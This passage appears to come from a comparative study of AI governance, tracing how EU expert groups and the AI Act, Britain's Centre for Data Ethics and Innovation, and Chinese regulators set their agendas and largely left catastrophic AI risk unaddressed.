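The group published the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* in December 2018. One section covered "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". The members reported that they disagreed about the whole section, and that the last part had been "highly controversial". They asked the public for help with it. The final version of April 2019 kept all five headings, but the group cut the longer-term part heavily:

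| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI, in the main text | A similar list, also naming superintelligence, in a footnote |
| Members' view of the examples | No agreement on how worrying they were | Some members took them seriously, but many thought them unrealistic |
| Loss of control | General AI that redesigns itself might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers had been careful | No explanation of how it might happen |
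| What to do | Spend money on reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Assess the topics regularly |

The 2016 White House report had already described machines that design their own successors. In a footnote to the draft, the expert group hosted by DG CONNECT added that nobody could be sure each successor would keep the original goals. The group wanted research in this field to meet safety conditions, and argued that a very large harm should not be ignored just because it was very unlikely. Its members were therefore asking about catastrophic AI risk before DG CONNECT had drafted any AI law.

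The best-known accounts of the cuts come from supporters of the passage. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind who belonged to the group, told a panel at the European Parliament that industry dominated the guidelines, that they were short-sighted and that they left issues unsolved, including general AI (Metzinger 2019, *AI at the service of society*). The mathematician Olle Haggstrom wrote that material he and Metzinger had prepared together did not make it into the final version (Haggstrom 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text on the subject anywhere.

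But according to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, companies were not the main opponents of the passage on longer-term concerns. It reports that two academics in the group, an ethicist and a philosopher, threatened to resign if those concerns stayed in. No second source appears to confirm this. If this is right, the strongest resistance came from scholars who thought the scenarios unrealistic, and a group sponsored by a different department might have had the same argument. AlgorithmWatch slightly overstates the cut by saying that only a footnote was left, since a short paragraph survived in the main text.

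The Commission endorsed the guidelines on the day they came out, but its follow-up dealt with their seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as privacy, transparency and human oversight. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes these at length, along with a trial of a checklist for companies, but omits the longer-term concerns. The group had asked for regular assessment of those concerns without naming anyone to do it, and its own mandate ended in July 2020, which left the question unassigned in the sense used earlier.

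### The white paper and the impact assessment

In June 2019 the expert group recommended new law, with rules that matched the level of risk and a precautionary approach to AI that posed unacceptable risks or threats of substantial harm. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. DG CONNECT needed more time, so in February 2020 the Commission instead published a white paper setting out its plans.

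The white paper grouped the dangers of AI under fundamental rights, safety and liability. It proposed binding rules only for high-risk AI systems. A use would normally count as high-risk if it was both in a sector where serious harm was likely, such as health care or transport, and could itself cause such harm. According to Smuha and Yeung, the Commission ignored the recommendation on precaution altogether. Two ethicists from the group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

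The Commission's public consultation asked people to rate six concerns: that AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody could explain, make compensation harder to get, or be inaccurate. Someone worried about losing control of advanced AI could have marked "safety" or written a comment, but officials counting the answers could not have distinguished that person from someone worried about a faulty product.

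Before the Commission proposes an important law, its officials write an impact assessment, which defines the problems and compares possible remedies. The one for AI named six problems. Two were harms, to safety and to fundamental rights. The others were that authorities lacked the powers to enforce existing law, that companies were unsure how the law applied to AI, that mistrust slowed adoption, and that national rules might divide the market. The officials then compared five options:

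1. A voluntary label for trustworthy AI.
2. Separate rules for particular sectors or uses.
3. Binding rules for high-risk AI in every sector.
4. The same rules, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI.
5. Binding rules for all AI.

The Commission chose the fourth option, which became its proposal of April 2021. The options differed in how much AI they covered and whether companies had to comply, but none made a developer's duties depend on how capable its system was. The fifth would have covered a powerful general-purpose system, but it would have applied the same rules to a spam filter, and its cost made it easy to reject.

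In December 2020, the Commission's internal board for checking impact assessments rejected the first version of the AI Act's assessment. The board approved it in March 2021, after DG CONNECT had revised it. This kind of review can expose weak evidence about the options in an assessment, but it is less likely to identify a danger that the assessment leaves out.

### Other directorates-general and the Parliament

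The directorate-general for justice (DG JUST) handles consumer law, data protection and fundamental rights. Its main contribution on AI was about compensation. In 2019 an expert group working with it reported on how people harmed by AI could claim damages, and in September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for them to prove fault. This could make developers more careful, but the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent to a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

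The directorate-general for the internal market and industry (DG GROW) was responsible for machinery law. The Commission proposed new machinery rules on the same day as the AI Act, with stricter checks where AI performed a safety function. DG GROW and DG CONNECT answered to the same commissioner and both worked mainly with industry, so DG GROW was less of a rival than DG JUST.

The Parliament had come much closer to asking about catastrophic risk. In May 2016 its legal affairs committee considered a draft resolution on robots and civil law by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. She warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and threaten people's control over what they had made, and even human survival. The resolution that the Parliament adopted in February 2017 kept only one part of this warning, that AI might surpass human intellect in the long term. It also asked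 the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. The Commission cited the resolution in its 2018 communication but did not propose an agency at the time.

This only partly supports the argument about ownership. As the argument would predict, a committee with no AI industry to promote raised the question earlier than DG CONNECT did. But most of the warning disappeared before the vote, and survival of the species was outside the remit of both the legal affairs committee and the digital directorate. Delvaux's personal interest may explain the passage better than her committee's responsibilities do.

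When the AI proposal arrived in 2021, the Parliament's committees spent months arguing over who should handle it. The internal-market committee had the first claim, but the civil liberties committee argued that police surveillance and discrimination were its responsibility, and other committees wanted a role too. In December 2021 the Parliament's political leaders put the internal-market and civil liberties committees jointly in charge, with one lead negotiator from each, and gave other committees a say over particular parts.

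The two negotiators published their first joint draft in April 2022. They proposed to ban software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime, and to let people complain to an authority and go to court. They also wanted to classify AI as high-risk if it generated articles or other complex text that readers might mistake for human writing. This would have covered some uses of large language models, but the negotiators were worried about deception rather than loss of control.

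DG JUST, DG GROW and the civil liberties committee therefore each added questions from their own field. This fits the view that an office's remit shapes the questions it asks, and suggests that giving the AI Act to any of them would not have produced rules on catastrophic risk. The comparison is imperfect because from April 2021 they were all reacting to a draft from DG CONNECT, and an office starting from scratch might have asked different questions.

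### Market-making or fundamental rights

Several scholars see the AI Act mainly as an effort to build a market. Regine Paul argues that officials used the idea of risk to build it. By banning a few uses of AI and tightly controlling others, they could present European AI as a brand that buyers everywhere would trust. Troels Krarup and Maja Horst (2023) read EU AI policy as a continuation of the digital single market. Ronit Justo-Hanani (2022) also treats economic competition as a major factor in the policy, alongside the EU's institutions and the preferences of domestic actors.

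In its plan with the member states, the European Commission aimed to make Europe the leading region for "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI". Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, that Europe had already lost parts of the technology race and hoped that ethical trustworthiness would be its unique selling point.

But trade alone can't easily explain what the Commission chose to regulate. It proposed to ban public authorities from scoring citizens, and its high-risk list included AI for asylum claims, welfare benefits and the courts. Companies sell such software, but an official thinking only of the market would have had little reason to start there. Smuha and Yeung criticise the Act for putting the market first, but they also point to rising public anger at technology companies from 2015 and to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy allegedly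 used personal data to manipulate voters. They think these made it politically impossible for the Commission to ignore rights.

Rights seem to have had a large influence on which uses the Commission listed, and the market more influence on the kind of rules it wrote for them. Neither account explains much about subjects that never reached the list. Rights groups had campaigned on face recognition and biased algorithms for years, and companies had complained about unclear rules, but few organisations in Brussels were pressing the Commission about loss of control over AI.

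### General-purpose AI in the Council

In the Council, telecommunications ministers were responsible for the AI proposal, and officials in the working party for telecommunications and the information society did most of the detailed work. Many of these officials came from ministries much like DG CONNECT. Yet the Council was the first to add general-purpose AI to the text, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

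The first version of the regulation left general-purpose AI largely unregulated. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, described general-purpose systems as those that perform widely useful functions such as translation, speech recognition and answering questions. It proposed that selling such a system should not by itself bring it under the regulation. Instead, a company that gave the system a regulated purpose, such as screening job applicants, would be responsible for complying.

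This would have been hard on the second company, which might be a small firm unable to examine a model that somebody else had trained. In May 2022 France, which then held the Council presidency, reversed the approach and proposed that developers should meet some of the high-risk requirements if their systems might be put to high-risk uses. The Czech presidency later softened this by leaving the Commission to decide how the requirements would apply. A developer could also avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had reason to expect misuse.

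The Council justified these rules as a fair sharing of responsibility among the companies that build and use AI. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, had urged EU lawmakers since 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. Its staff included Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the 2019 essay that applied Kingdon's theory to catastrophic AI risk. The campaign may have helped put general-purpose systems on the agenda, but the ministers didn't give extreme risks as their reason for the rules.

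Smuha and Yeung connect the Council's provisions to the popularity of applications such as ChatGPT, but earlier language and image models are a more likely influence. Although the ministers adopted their position on 6 December 2022, the text was dated 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the main ideas were months older.

The same text introduced the research exemption that the final Act kept. The ministers accepted that a general-purpose system could be dangerous when a customer used it, but they gave its developer no new duties while the system was still experimental.

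## An advisory body and its sponsor: the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Britain's digital department created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and intended to make it permanent, unlike DG CONNECT's temporary expert group. The CDEI began work in late 2018. One of its jobs was to look ahead at new AI technologies and how to govern them, which could have included studying catastrophic AI risk. There is no sign that a minister ever told it to avoid the subject, but it spent its first years mostly on online targeting, biased algorithms and data sharing.

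### How a sponsor can steer without giving orders

A sponsoring department can keep its advisory body away from an unwelcome subject by asking it to work on something else. Two large commissions will keep a small team busy for a year. The department may also choose the board, set the budget and decide how seriously to take each report. If it supplies the staff, many of them will later want other jobs in the department, and they can guess which projects their future managers would like.

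Advisers themselves also choose questions on which the government is ready to act, because few people want to write reports that ministers ignore. In its first strategy, CDEI (2019) planned to judge its progress partly by how far government, industry and regulators adopted its recommendations. This measure was sensible for most of its work, but it would have counted against a study of catastrophic AI risk. No office was responsible for that subject, so none was likely to adopt the advice.

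None of this is necessarily improper. A government that pays for advice can reasonably want help with the decisions it has to make that year.

### Three bodies for AI

In 2018 the government was setting up three new bodies for AI. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) explained how they would share the work in its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). The Office for AI, a joint unit of DCMS and the business department, would carry out the AI Sector Deal and coordinate AI policy across government. The AI Council would bring together leading figures from industry and academia to promote the sector's growth, with the Office for AI as its secretariat. DCMS alone sponsored the Centre, which would advise on the governance of data and AI.

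The three bodies' roles overlapped. The Office for AI's mission was to drive "responsible and innovative" uptake of AI, so it had some interest in ethics, and the Centre had "innovation" in its name. The Centre said in 2019 that it shared the other two bodies' aim of promoting innovation but did not promote the industry. None of the three was specifically tasked with tracking how capable AI was becoming or what might happen if a company lost control of it. Questions about this would most naturally have gone to the Centre.

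### The terms of reference

DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government's reply to the consultation, set out the Centre's final terms of reference in November 2018. The Centre had three functions: to analyse and anticipate risks and opportunities, to identify best practice, and to advise the government on the need for action. The first included scanning the horizon for "new and emerging data-driven and AI-based technologies and associated governance implications". The clause did not limit how far ahead the Centre could look or how large a harm it could consider.

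The consultation had been even more encouraging. In it, the department wrote that the Centre should anticipate longer-term issues, particularly those needing action now to reduce a later risk. People worried about losing control of AI were making much the same argument for starting work early.

But the terms also required the Centre to consider the economic effects of its advice, including the UK's "attractiveness as a place to invest" in data-driven technologies. The Centre could still give advice that investors disliked, and the same list called for its advice to be independent and impartial. However, if it had wanted to recommend that companies obtain a licence before training the most capable AI systems, it would have had to consider the lost investment. The terms did not similarly require it to consider unlikely disasters.

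Arrangements outside the terms probably mattered more. The chair had to agree the yearly work programme with the digital secretary, whereas in June the department had written only that the chair would work "in dialogue" with the minister. The Centre was legally part of the department, and the department's civil servants made up its staff, although it recruited some people from universities, charities and technology companies.

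The draft terms had also required the Centre to report regularly to Parliament on whether AI regulation was adequate, but the final terms omitted this duty. Instead, the government promised that the minister would lay the Centre's annual report before Parliament and that the government would respond to substantive recommendations within six months.

### How the Centre chose its subjects

The consultation proposed six themes: targeting, fairness, transparency, liability, data access, and intellectual property and ownership. Transparency came closest to catastrophic AI risk, because the department included under it the question of when people should keep control over decisions. It meant decisions such as who gets a job interview, rather than control over a system that resists its operators. The government was willing to add themes if they related directly to governance and regulation.

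The government also chose the Centre's first projects. In the 2018 Autumn Budget, it commissioned reviews of how companies use data to shape what people see online and of bias in algorithmic decisions. The board members' terms began after that Budget, on 26 November, according to Diversity UK's *New board for Centre for Data Ethics*. CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* record that at the board's first meeting, in December, staff presented the two reviews as projects already agreed with government. The department had also committed the Centre to work on data sharing. The board could influence how the Centre carried out these projects but had little say over whether they came first.

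For later projects, the Centre published nine questions to help it choose. Imagine that somebody on the staff had proposed a study of whether companies might lose control of advanced AI. The proposal would have done well on potential impact, since that question expressly included long-term risks. It would also have done well on whether the Centre would be duplicating other people's work, at least within government. It would probably have done badly on four others:

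- whether there was a recognised need for immediate action
- how concerned the public was
- whether the Centre had the capacity to reach an effective solution
- how well the work fitted the priorities of the digital department and the wider government

The remaining three questions concerned the Centre's mission, how the issue was developing, and whether the work could be combined with other projects. A supporter and a sceptic would have answered these differently. The Centre used the questions as a guide, so the board could have approved the study without a good answer to every one.

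Not all the pressure came from the sponsor. The suggestion to give public concern more weight came up at the board's first meeting. Some members may also have thought catastrophic risk too implausible to study. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher on the first board, had argued in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but very implausible in practice. The same members might have made the same choices on a more independent board.

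The Centre was therefore allowed to study catastrophic AI risk, and the horizon-scanning clause came close to requiring it. The main obstacle was the lack of reward for doing so. The minutes of the board meetings in December 2018, November 2020 and January 2021 record no proposal to study the subject and no minister refusing one, but they are short summaries, and the board had decided to keep its papers closed.

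### The two reviews

The Centre published its final report on online targeting in February 2020. It recommended that the planned regulator for online harms oversee how platforms target people, and that independent researchers get secure access to the platforms' data. The report on bias followed in November 2020, eight months later than planned, and covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. In it, the Centre called for a legal duty on public bodies to be open about algorithms that influence significant decisions about individuals. This idea led to the UK's algorithmic transparency standard.

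The Centre also wrote short papers on emerging technology, including deepfakes, smart speakers and facial recognition, though they dealt mostly with products that people could already buy or use.

### The AI Barometer

The Centre came closest to a general survey of AI risk in its AI Barometer, which CDEI (2020) published in June of that year. More than 100 people from industry, government, universities and civil society took part. The method had four main steps:

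1. Staff collected risks from research, policy papers and interviews, usually about 25 for each of five sectors.
2. In each sector, about 17 to 20 panel members compared the risks two at a time. In one survey they chose the risk more likely to occur within three years, and in another the more harmful one.
3. A statistical model turned these choices, more than 4,700 in all, into scores from 0 to 100 for likelihood and for impact.
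4. Staff multiplied the two scores to produce an overall ranking, and each panel met to discuss three of the risks that scored highly on both.

The top risks varied by sector:

| Sector | Examples of the top risks |
|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Inaccurate or intrusive facial recognition; biased predictions of reoffending |
| Financial services | Biased credit scores and insurance prices; more damaging cyberattacks |
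| Health and social care | False health information; biased algorithms; worse health inequalities |
| Digital and social media | Manipulation and political targeting; the market power of platforms |
| Energy and utilities | Too little use of AI, with the loss of its public benefits; overstretched regulators |

Algorithmic bias ranked highly almost everywhere. The Centre had a category called "AI safety", but its examples were dangerous self-driving cars, sudden market crashes caused by trading software, facial recognition that fails in poor light, and worse cyberattacks.

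Each step would have made a catastrophic risk less likely to get attention. Staff looked for risks by sector, and the loss of control of a general-purpose system isn't specific to a sector such as policing or energy. The three-year limit excluded most of people's worries about advanced AI. If two risks seemed equally likely, panel members had to choose the one that would do harm sooner.

Multiplying impact by likelihood could also have hidden a catastrophic risk. If loss of control of AI had been on the list, and every panel member had thought it the worst outcome but the least likely, it would have scored 100 for impact and 0 for likelihood, giving an overall score of 0. A moderate risk with 50 for each would have scored 2,500. The Centre warned that a score of 0 meant only that a risk seemed less likely than the others on the list, not that it was impossible, but multiplying by 0 treats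 it as impossible. The scores also came from rankings, so a disaster that killed millions could score no higher for impact than whichever risk would have ranked first without it. However, the Centre also listed the five most harmful risks in each sector separately, and a catastrophic risk could have appeared there.

The Centre was open about these limits. It described the method as experimental and said it would work on longer-term issues through a "Futures function" planned for 2020. According to CDEI minutes, the board had also heard plans in late 2019 for more horizon scanning in the following year's programme.

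The panels found gaps in responsibility for existing AI. In health care, for example, several regulators might have a claim to oversee the same use of AI, and it was often unclear which of them should act. This makes it less surprising that nobody had settled who was responsible for systems that didn't yet exist.

### Why data ethics was a reasonable choice

More than 100 organisations and individuals replied to the government's consultation in 2018, and they mostly wanted the Centre to do the work it went on to do. They named data monopolies, predictive algorithms in policing, the use of data in political campaigns and bias in automated recruitment as issues that needed immediate attention. Some businesses complained of too much emphasis on ethics, while charities and academics worried that the Centre would be too close to industry to challenge bad practice.

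Respondents to the consultation included Google, DeepMind and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies both the near-term and long-term effects of AI. So people who knew about the more extreme risks had a chance to raise them. The government's summary of the replies doesn't mention such risks, but that is weak evidence that nobody raised them. The department had also asked for views on a list of themes it had already written, which may have influenced what respondents chose to mention.

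Algorithms were also causing real harm, and the Centre would have looked badly out of touch if it had spent 2020 on superintelligence. That summer, after the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned the results within days. Roger Taylor chaired both the regulator and the Centre.

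Some work on data ethics could also help with more capable AI. A government needs people who can test a system and explain the results, whether it is worried about biased recruitment software or the safety of a powerful model. But data ethics usually starts with information about people and what an organisation does with it. Someone trained to ask whether a company has consent to use medical records may not think to ask whether its AI system could copy itself to another computer.

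### The end of the promise of independence

In 2018 the government promised to establish the Centre in law, which would have made it harder for ministers to change or abolish. The department thought this was the best way to secure the Centre's long-term credibility, and most of those consulted agreed. Policy Connect, a think tank, reported that an all-party group of parliamentarians wanted to go further and called for Parliament to oversee the Centre to protect citizens' rights. Greater independence might therefore have produced bolder work on rights and consent, but not necessarily any work on catastrophic risk.

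By November 2020 the board and its sponsor had different priorities. The department had drafted a National Data Strategy to support economic growth, and the CDEI minutes for that month record a discussion of the "general omission of 'ethics'" from it. The board advised the department to give ethics a clearer role. At the same meeting, the board learned that the department would work with the Centre and outside consultants to clarify the Centre's purpose.

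At the next meeting, in January 2021, the department steered the Centre without giving it orders. The digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, attended, praised the Centre's work and called it central to the government's data plans. According to the CDEI minutes, the board then heard that ministers would decide budgets in the spring, that its members' terms would end in May, and that the department was designing the process for choosing the new board. The consultants suggested that the Centre focus on particular topics rather than try to cover all data-driven technology. Some members still argued for a statutory body, perhaps one answerable to Parliament.

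In September 2021, the minister John Whittingdale announced a new role for the Centre in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). The Centre would concentrate on "current government priorities", and its main job would be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. Whittingdale judged its existing status "adequate" for this and dropped the plan for a statutory body. The Centre would no longer report to Parliament separately from its department.

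CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) presented the Centre's move from writing principles to helping organisations apply them as a natural next step. The three new areas of work were responsible data sharing, public-sector projects and AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems work as they should and giving others reason to trust the results. All three matched the National Data Strategy. The National AI Strategy, published later that month, included a sentence on the long-term risk of general AI, but the Centre's contribution to it was a plan for the assurance industry.

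The new advisory board included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI. The minister opened the board's first meeting, in October 2021, by naming Britain's competitive advantage among her priorities. Staff then asked members an open question about which risks in the wider "ecosystem" the Centre could help to reduce. Although the board included someone familiar with the most advanced AI, the main answer recorded in the CDEI minutes was about commercial risks to the British technology sector, such as its tendency to invent things but fail to sell them on a large scale. Members may have raised other risks that the minutes leave out.

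### New work in 2023

In February 2023 the government moved the Centre and the Office for AI to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ChatGPT had been out for about two months, and ministers soon became much more interested in the dangers of advanced AI. The Centre's work changed accordingly. CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2023) show that by September its staff were helping to prepare the government's AI Safety Summit and leading its response to a parliamentary inquiry into large language models. Staff told the board that, for the summit, "safety" meant long-term risks from the most advanced AI.

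This fits the prediction that new tasks bring new questions, because many of the same civil servants began working on long-term risk once ministers wanted them to. But ChatGPT had already been released and the department was also new, so the assignment alone may not have been enough to change their questions.

The board was less enthusiastic. Its members found the word "safety" ambiguous and warned that the government's presentation of the summit might be divisive. They also worried about who would support the Centre's existing work, especially on algorithmic transparency, while so many staff were busy with the summit. By this time the sponsoring department was asking about catastrophic risk, while its independent advisers wanted to protect the earlier agenda. The Centre's narrow focus before 2023 therefore can't be blamed entirely on pressure from the department.

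That was the last meeting of the board, which closed on 9 September 2023. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the government had not publicly announced the closure. In a parliamentary answer the next month, published on Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), the minister Viscount Camrose said that the members' fixed terms had ended and that the Centre would draw on a wider range of experts from across the department.

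In 2019 the Centre called itself an independent adviser. By late September 2023, it wrote in *Championing responsible innovation* that it "leads the Government's work" on trustworthy innovation. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name dropped "ethics" and added "adoption", which had been the Office for AI's job in 2018. By the time it was renamed, the unit was an ordinary part of the department, which could merge or close it without asking Parliament. Its present status is unclear.

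## Divided jurisdiction in China: the science ministry, the cyberspace regulator and the industry ministry

In China, three national bodies competed for influence over AI policy, and each developed its own way of governing AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology sponsored ethics principles, the Cyberspace Administration of China wrote binding rules, and a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tested and certified products. Britain's digital and business departments, by contrast, carried out much of their AI policy through one joint office.

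Under *divided jurisdiction*, several bodies have recognised responsibility for parts of a subject, but none is responsible for the whole. No lead department is clearly accountable if something goes wrong, so each body can reasonably assume that another is dealing with a new problem.

Division could also have the opposite effect, because competing bodies have a reason to claim a new subject before their rivals do, and one may notice a danger that another overlooks. If competition worked this way, a government body should have been more likely to take responsibility for catastrophic AI risk in China than in Britain or the EU.

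### The three bodies and their tools

Zeng reports that four central agencies fought for control of AI policy. The fourth was the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, which had only a limited role in AI until 2023. The other three had quite different purposes:

| | Science ministry | Cyberspace Administration | Industry ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Research and development | Control of online content, and later also cybersecurity and data | Industrial and commercial uses of technology |
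| Main tools for AI | Research plans and funding, ethics principles | Binding rules, orders to companies, a registry of algorithms | Technical standards, testing and certification |
| Main AI documents, 2017–2022 | National plan (2017), governance principles (2019), ethical norms (2021) | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and synthetic media (2022) | Industry action plan (2017), think tank's paper on trustworthy AI (2021) |

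The Cyberspace Administration, founded in 2014, belongs to both the Communist Party and the government. It was the most powerful of the three bodies on AI and had the most direct means of making companies obey. In *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored*, Sheehan (2022), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described its approach as the most mature and the science ministry's as the lightest.

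The industry ministry worked mainly through its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). In July 2021 CAICT and a research laboratory at the online retailer JD published a paper on "trustworthy AI", a term for systems that are reliable, unbiased and explainable. That November CAICT issued its first certificates, for facial recognition systems. The ministry's leaders had not yet published their own policy on trustworthy AI, so it is unclear how far CAICT spoke for them.

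The Cyberspace Administration published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms in September. Within about three months, one body had asked whether AI products worked properly, another what algorithms were showing the public, and a third how researchers and companies ought to behave. All three belonged to the same government and worked under the same national AI plan, so their differences are good evidence that remits affect the questions officials ask. The comparison is imperfect because the documents are of different kinds, and voluntary norms can be more ambitious than rules that a regulator has to enforce.

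### The 2017 plan and the ethics documents

The State Council's plan of July 2017 set a timetable for governing AI, alongside the industry targets it is best known for. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to have ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, a first set of AI laws and the ability to assess and control the security of AI systems by 2025, and a more complete legal and ethical system by 2030.

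Some of the plan's aims could have led officials to consider catastrophic AI risk. The plan called for an early-warning mechanism, solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios, and research into how AI might develop. It also called for China to study "robot alienation" with other countries. The phrase might mean robots turning against human purposes, but the plan didn't explain it.

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan made employment the near-term priority for supervising AI and social ethics the long-term one. An official who followed these priorities would have had little reason to spend much time on the risk of an unprecedented disaster. The plan also left most of this work unassigned. It put an implementation office in the science ministry and created a committee to advise on strategic questions, but left later documents to specify which bodies were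 responsible for which tasks.

The science ministry gained a good deal from the plan. Sheehan thinks the ministry was probably the plan's lead author (*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*). Zeng cites a commentator who saw the plan as the ministry's attempt to assert power over high technology, since the new office gave it influence over research that other ministries and the national academies had steered.

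An expert committee connected to the ministry published eight governance principles in June 2019, including privacy, fairness, shared responsibility and "agile governance", meaning that regulators should adapt as the technology changes. DigiChina's translation, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, lists "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" AI as one of the committee's aims. The translators used the slash because one Chinese word covers both safety and security.

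The committee went further in its ethical norms of September 2021. Under these, people should have the right to stop an AI system at any time, and should "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, 2021). The norms applied to research and development as well as products, unlike most duties in the EU's proposal of the same year.

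But the committee did not say how anyone would enforce the norms, and it set no penalties. It also told readers neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks. This is reasonable advice, but a researcher worried about losing control of AI might have feared that a manager would accuse her of exaggerating.

The science ministry was also working on ethics reviews, in which a committee examines research for possible harm. CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021) shows that the ministry's July draft called for reviews of research that might endanger human life, social stability, privacy or the environment. The party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the final version in March 2022, naming AI, medicine and the life sciences as the three fields of particular concern. Such a review can happen before a company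 sells anything, so it is better suited than most product rules to the risk of losing control of an experimental system. However, the ministry wanted universities, laboratories and companies to set up their own committees, whose members would have been judging the work of their colleagues or employer.

### From news feeds to delivery workers

China's first major binding regulation on AI covers recommendation algorithms, the programs that decide which articles, videos or products a person sees online, but it doesn't contain the term "artificial intelligence". *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the regulation back to a dispute over the news app Toutiao.

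By 2016 China's most popular news app was Toutiao, owned by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app matched people with what interested them and needed no editor-in-chief. This directly challenged the Communist Party, which since 1949 had decided which stories Chinese media promoted and could always hold a person responsible for the choice. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied within days that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary.

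In December 2017 the Cyberspace Administration's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers to criticise them for spreading vulgar content. In April 2018 the national regulator ordered app stores to stop offering Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator then permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. The two bodies were competing to be strict with the same company, and rivalry of this kind might lead to more oversight.

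The Cyberspace Administration knew more about censorship than about machine learning, so it got technical help in preparing its rules from CAICT, the think tank of its rival, the industry ministry. In early 2019 the administration asked an industry alliance led in practice by CAICT to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee wrote a pledge for companies to sign and technical requirements for recommendation systems, and by 2020 the alliance was offering a certificate for trustworthy news recommendations.

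In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into food delivery. The two largest companies used algorithms to set routes, deadlines and pay. Their drivers were running red lights and riding against traffic to avoid being late, and some had died. The article spread widely online and made the public angry at the companies. In July 2021, the Cyberspace Administration and the market regulator led seven agencies in telling delivery platforms not to impose the strictest deadlines their algorithms could calculate.

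The next month the Cyberspace Administration included protections for such workers in its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. *Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2021) shows the agency as the only issuing body at that stage. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article was the reason for the protections. The protections became Article 20 of the final rules, which requires companies that use algorithms to schedule work to respect workers' rights to pay and rest.

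Three more bodies signed the final version: the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) lists "More bureaucracies at the table" first among the changes from the draft. The final text also barred companies from using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair business practices. Sheehan attributes this clause to the market regulator, which enforces competition law and was then investigating several large technology companies.

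The science ministry did not sign the binding rules, although it and eight other bodies had signed a three-year road map for governing online algorithms in September 2021. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, thinks its focus on research made it less suited to regulating online content. This division of work was understandable, but the ministry that did not sign was the one whose experts had written about keeping AI under human control.

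In practice, the recommendation rules had something close to a lead department, although no single department owned the wider subject of AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) states that the Administration adopted the rules at one of its own meetings, on 16 November 2021.

Article 20 fits poorly with the argument about ownership. Workers' pay and rest had no clear link to the Cyberspace Administration's main concerns, yet within a year of the article's publication it had helped to issue guidance on the subject and drafted a binding rule. That easily meets the earlier standard for serious follow-up. The Administration also monitors online discussion, which makes its officials unusually sensitive to public anger, so one could argue that its remit led it to the problem. But this explanation was made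 in hindsight, and a remit that includes whatever makes people angry online could explain the Administration's interest in almost any subject.

### Synthetic media and the registry

The rules on synthetic media began as a response to face-swapping. In February 2019 a video that swapped one actress's face for another's spread across the Chinese internet. By April a legislative committee had proposed changing the civil code to ban such uses of a person's likeness. That August Zao, a face-swapping app, became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese app store. In November the Cyberspace Administration and two other bodies hurriedly issued a rule requiring labels on false video and audio.

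In May 2020 the technology company Tencent's research institute published a report proposing the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfake" and describing many useful applications, some unrelated to face-swapping. The Cyberspace Administration adopted the term in the regulation that followed, with a similarly broad definition that included AI-generated text. Tencent may therefore have helped bring much more of the technology under regulation than officials first intended.

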